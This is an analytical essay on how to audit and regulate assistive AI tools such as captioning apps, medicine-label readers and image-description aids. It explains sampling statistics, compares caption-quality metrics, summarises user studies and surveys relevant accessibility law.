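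Anthropic's constitution sets a useful minimum. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. For assistive AI, this should also cover partial answers. If a system leaves a word out of a caption without saying so, a user who can't check the caption has no reason to look elsewhere.

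An app could explain its restrictions during setup, mention a restriction when it affects an answer, and list them all when the user asks. It doesn't have to repeat them all in every answer, because the list would soon become as easy to ignore as a general disclaimer. It should also announce when an update changes its restrictions, because users who learned the old ones would otherwise have no way to notice.

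An AAC device user who can't read may not be able to find a word on a list of blocked vocabulary. Someone other than the person who blocked the words, such as an independent therapist, should also go through the list with the user and ask what they want to be able to say.

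## How others can check the system on users' behalf

A sighted auditor holding a medicine bottle can check an app's reading of the label, and a hearing auditor with a recording can check captions. Auditors cannot check every output, so they have to choose a sample, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose it.

### How many outputs to audit

Suppose auditors check *n* outputs at random. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that they find none is:

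(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5 percent, a clean audit is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The chance equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3 / *n*, which gives the upper limit on the true rate. The table also shows the auditors' working time, assuming two minutes per output.

| Outputs audited, with no serious errors | True rate is below (95% confidence) | Time |
|---|---|---|
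| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

If the auditors find one serious error in 300 outputs, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Even after a clean audit of 300 outputs, an app that answers a million questions a day could still be making almost 10,000 serious errors a day.

This calculation assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only 80 percent, finding no serious errors in 300 outputs puts the rate of such errors below about 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. Developers can measure what share of errors auditors miss by planting known errors in the sample. They also need to repeat the audit when they change the model, because the old result may not apply to the new version.

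### Why rare errors need targeted tests

Suppose one question in 100 is about medicine. A random audit of 3,000 outputs would include only about 30 medical answers. If the audit found no serious errors, the overall rate of serious errors would be below 0.1 percent, but the rate for medicine could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

Lowering the limit for medicine to 1 percent takes about 300 medicine answers. A random sample of all outputs would need about 30,000 outputs to include that many, so auditors should sample medicine questions separately.

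Some errors are too rare for random audits to catch. Developers can test for these by creating difficult cases, for example by photographing the same bottles in focus and out of focus, or by recording people saying "fifteen" and "fifty" through a mask. The testers know the right answers because they chose the bottles and wrote the script. These tests measure how well a system handles hard cases but not how often users meet them, so developers should publish the results separately from those of random audits.

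They should also publish error rates for each task. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app was much less reliable at answering questions about text than at describing photos, and one overall figure would have hidden the difference. With each error rate, they need to report the share of questions the app declined, because an app can avoid errors by answering almost nothing.

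### Three ways to score a caption

Auditors also have to decide how much each error matters. The three caption metrics below treat severity differently:

- **Word error rate (WER)** treats every error equally.
- **Automated Caption Evaluation 2 (ACE2)** uses a language model to estimate how important each affected word is. If one word replaces another, it also considers how different their meanings are.
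- **Number, Edition, Recognition (NER)** relies on trained assessors, who decide how serious each error is. It covers both changes made in editing and words the captioner or software misrecognised.

Suppose a doctor says, "You can take the blue tablets with food, but do not take them with the painkillers you have at home." The table gives scores for three faulty captions of this 20-word sentence. The NER scores use the metric's usual weights, which deduct 0.25 for a minor error and 1 for a serious one, then divide by the number of words in the caption.

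| Change to the sentence | WER | ACE2 | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the blue tablets" becomes "blue tablets" | 5% | Low | 98.7 |
| "do not take" becomes "do take" | 5% | Higher, if the model rates "not" as important | 94.7 |
| "do not" becomes "don't", and "you have" is missing | 20% | Probably low | 100 |

The third caption has the highest word error rate (WER), although it is the only one with no error that an assessor would count. The dangerous second caption has the same WER as the harmless first one.

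NER handles this sentence best, but its average can hide a dangerous error in a longer text. If "not" were the only error in a 300-word conversation, the NER score would be 99.7. A score of 98 counts as good, but a 1,000-word transcript with 20 serious errors could reach it. A medical captioning service should therefore report the number of serious errors as well as the average.

WER takes the least work of the three because software can calculate it from a correct transcript. ACE2 currently also requires someone to match the sentences by hand. NER takes the most work, since assessors need the original video, but it is the only one that covers punctuation, speaker labels and descriptions of sounds.

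Even WER depends on scoring choices that may not be published with it. Some software treats "don't" and "do not" as the same, which would cut the third caption's WER to 10 percent. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) scored the same 691,648 transcripts in 52 languages with three sets of rules. The average WER was 43.4 percent with one set, 39.6 percent with another and 35.7 percent with its own. A company could therefore lower its published error rate just by changing how it scores the transcripts.

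### Do the metrics match viewers' ratings?

Thompson and colleagues compared all three metrics with ratings from their survey of 216 caption users. The survey used 70 clips of live American television, including news, sports and financial programmes. Each clip had two sets of captions: the broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, and automatic ones from AppTek, a company that supplies broadcasters.

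Participants saw both kinds of captions with and without their usual delay, which is longer for broadcast captions. Each person watched 16 clips, four in each condition, and rated the captions' quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7. Eighty-six people took part twice, with new clips the second time, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings.

| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
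| Average WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Average ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average NER (higher is better) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips with an NER score of at least 98 | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Quality rating, no delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality rating, with delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding, no delay | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Understanding, with delay | 4.74 | 5.49 |
| Correlation of quality rating with WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
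| Correlation of quality rating with ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| Correlation of quality rating with NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Broadcast captions had almost twice the WER of automatic ones, yet viewers rated the two about equally when there was no delay. WER, ACE2 and NER all tracked viewers' ratings less closely for automatic captions than for broadcast ones. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is neutral between the two kinds. Compared with viewers' ratings, WER and ACE2 overestimated the quality of automatic captions, while NER slightly underestimated it.

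Delay bothered hard-of-hearing viewers most. They rated broadcast captions about two points lower when the captions were delayed. Reducing the delay would probably help viewers more than slightly improving accuracy.

The study used one captioning company, and the American viewers who took part were more educated than the general population. The researchers couldn't tell how each broadcaster had made its captions, so the comparison is not strictly between people and machines.

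### What ratings can and cannot validate

Thompson and colleagues treat viewers' experience as the standard that a metric should match. This makes sense for delay and readability, which deaf viewers can judge better than a hearing auditor can, but less sense for accuracy, because viewers can't rate errors they don't notice.

One of the most common NER errors in the broadcast captions was the deletion of whole stretches of speech, which can leave no visible gap. Metric scores may therefore differ from viewers' judgments either because the metrics don't reflect what matters or because they count errors that viewers missed.

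Some participants could check the captions by listening, since 57 percent used audio with captions at least sometimes and 28 percent always did. But a person with some hearing may catch only part of the speech, and the published results don't separate the ratings of people who listened from those of people who didn't. The understanding scores have the same weakness, because participants rated their own understanding instead of taking a quiz.

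A better study would ask deaf viewers to rate a clip's captions, then show them a correct transcript and let them rate the captions again. The first rating would measure how good the captions seemed, and the second would show which errors mattered to viewers once they knew about them. Researchers could then compare the metrics with the second rating, so that hearing assessors would not decide alone which errors are serious.

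### Correction during a conversation

Audits help future users, but a person who can hear the speech can also correct captions as they appear. *Towards Improving Real-Time Head-Worn Display Caption Mediated Conversations with Speaker Feedback* (Kang, Layton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether speakers would do this if they could see their own captions. Twenty hearing people acted out renewing a driving licence with a hearing researcher, who played a clerk relying on captions in smart glasses.

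When speakers could see the captions, they corrected 3.15 more errors without being asked, and the clerk asked for 1.85 fewer repetitions. The completed forms had 1.15 fewer mistakes on average, although other averages in the paper imply a larger drop. The task took about 30 seconds longer and felt like more work. Seven participants preferred not to see the captions, and some said reading them made it harder to keep eye contact.

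*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) uses corrections to improve the speech recogniser itself. It captions the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which recognisers often get wrong. A hearing partner corrects or flags errors, and the speaker can accept, change or reject each correction. A language model then writes short sentences containing the corrected words, the speaker records them, and the system trains on the recordings before the next round.

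Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing people each read five scripts of about 600 words and recorded about five minutes of extra speech. The median word error rate fell from 49.5 percent in the first round to 34.5 percent in the last, and every speaker had a lower rate at the end. The study did not test whether five minutes of ordinary sentences would have helped as much, so it can't show how much of the gain came from targeting the errors.

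The hearing partners made about 72 edits or flags per session. At these error rates, the four scripts they corrected would have contained roughly 800 to 1,200 errors. An edit could cover several words, but the partners clearly left most errors alone. Some did so deliberately, concentrating on words the system repeatedly got wrong. That is a sensible way to train a recogniser, but the captions a deaf person reads would still contain many errors.

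Developers can't simply reuse the system to caption hearing people for deaf readers. In the study, speakers could reject a bad correction because they knew what they had meant to say. A deaf person reading someone else's speech wouldn't know what the speaker meant, so a mistaken correction would add another error they couldn't check.

### When the checker relies on AI too

The person checking needs to understand the source as well as see it. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 12 staff members whose offices make course material accessible. The staff described figures from papers on human-computer interaction, a field most of them knew little about, first alone and then with ChatGPT-4o.

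Eleven experts in the field compared a selection of the descriptions. Those written with AI scored higher than those written without it for accuracy (4.27 vs. 3.73 out of 5) and completeness (4.41 vs. 3.80). Staff also worked faster with AI. Without AI, two could not finish in the time allowed.

The people using ChatGPT to describe figures did little checking. About 65 percent of their prompts simply asked it to write a description, and fewer than 10 percent asked it to improve one. Staff who knew little about the field often accepted the output without evaluating it. One expert noticed that a description placed a set of classroom devices in the middle of each group of tables, when some were at the end. A sighted person with no special knowledge could have caught this by comparing the description with the figure.

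The study didn't include descriptions written by AI alone, so it can't show whether the staff improved ChatGPT's output. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice may have improved their later descriptions. No blind readers rated the results. The study is good evidence that AI can help staff with unfamiliar figures, but weak evidence that a blind student can rely on the staff to catch the AI's errors.

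Universities could make the check more reliable by asking staff to write down a figure's main labels and numbers before seeing the AI's description. Someone who knows the subject could then review the figures a student needs for an exam.

### What the law requires

Caption rules in the United States set no accuracy percentage. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates television, describes the quality standards it adopted in 2014 as "non-quantitative" (FCC, 2014). The commission declined to adopt specific performance metrics, according to *FCC Adopts Closed Caption Quality Standards* (2014), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

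Enforcement of US caption rules depends heavily on complaints. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a viewer has 60 days to report a problem, and the company that distributes the channel must investigate and reply within 30 days. If the FCC keeps finding signs of poor captions, the company must submit a plan and carry out spot checks. These audits begin only after a pattern of problems, and viewers can't report errors they don't notice.

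In August 2026, the FCC reduced the related paperwork. Its *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026) exempts many programme makers from certifying compliance if their channel or network certifies for them, and ends distributors' duty to make "best efforts" to collect certificates of caption quality. Programmes that needed captions before still need them, so the headline of The Desk's *FCC ends enforcement of closed captions on public access TV* (2026) overstates the change. Certificates are only companies' statements about their own captions, so losing some matters less than the lack of regular measurement.

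Another US rule requires the websites and apps of state and local governments, including public universities, to follow version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard that calls for text descriptions of images and captions for video. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for larger governments from April 2026 to April 2027, and the deadline for smaller ones to April 2028. A congressman argued for more time on the grounds that generative AI could not reliably make science and mathematics material accessible without human oversight.

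The guidelines set no error rate either, and they give no instructions on using generative AI, as Raees and colleagues point out. Checking that an image has a description reveals little about how good the description is. Raees and colleagues cite a study of about 20,000 papers in which only 8.5 percent passed an automated check for image descriptions, and the papers that passed did not always have meaningful descriptions.

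Britain and Canada have gone further on measuring television captions. Thompson and colleagues report that regulators in both countries have adopted NER. Britain's Ofcom set out its approach to measuring live subtitles in 2013, and Canada's regulator issued mandatory accuracy standards for live English-language television in 2019. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required services that carry television programmes to transmit subtitles with adequate quality and in time with the sound, but it sets no accuracy percentage.

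Canada's standard comes closest to setting a required accuracy level for AI output, since it presumably applies to broadcasters' automatic captions. It does not cover a captioning app used in a doctor's office. None of these rules sets an accuracy level for an app that reads medicine labels to blind people.

### Learning from reported errors

App developers could adopt the useful parts of the FCC's complaint system without waiting for a law. A complaint should include the answer, the time and the model version, plus the photo or recording if the user agrees to share it. The developer should then investigate and tell the user what it found.

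Helpers need to be able to file reports too, since they can notice errors that users can't. A pharmacist who finds that an app misread a label could report it with the patient's permission. Reports can't show how common an error is, because most errors go unnoticed and nobody knows how many similar answers were right. But a single report that an app read "15 mg" as "50 mg" is enough reason to test hundreds of similar labels.

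### Privacy and the burden on helpers

Random audits of real use are the best way to estimate error rates, but they require someone to look at users' photos or listen to their conversations. A photo of a medicine bottle may reveal the user's name and illness, and a recording of a medical visit also captures what the doctor says. AAC messages are even harder to audit, because only the user knows what they meant to say.

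Developers could ask users for permission to audit a random sample of the outputs they receive, with names removed where possible and the material deleted afterwards. People who agree may use the app differently from those who refuse, and they may leave out their most sensitive photos. Auditors would then see too few of the medical and financial questions where errors matter most. Testers can fill part of this gap without exposing users' private information by staging cases themselves, such as buying a bottle of tablets and photographing it.

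Live correction raises a different privacy problem, because the system learns from a person's voice. Some of Wu and Jain's participants worried that someone could clone their voices, and they wanted the right to delete their recordings. Training the model on the user's own device would reduce this risk.

Correcting captions also takes a lot of effort from friends and colleagues. One deaf participant said, "I don't want to burden colleagues or friends", while others preferred help from people who already knew their speech well. Both groups were more willing to make the effort for a work meeting than for casual conversation. An employer could pay a captioner for important meetings, so a deaf employee doesn't have to ask a colleague to correct captions and take part in the discussion at the same time.

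Companies should pay for audits of their own products. A company with a million users can easily fund a hundred hours of checking, which would be far too much to ask of one blind person's family.
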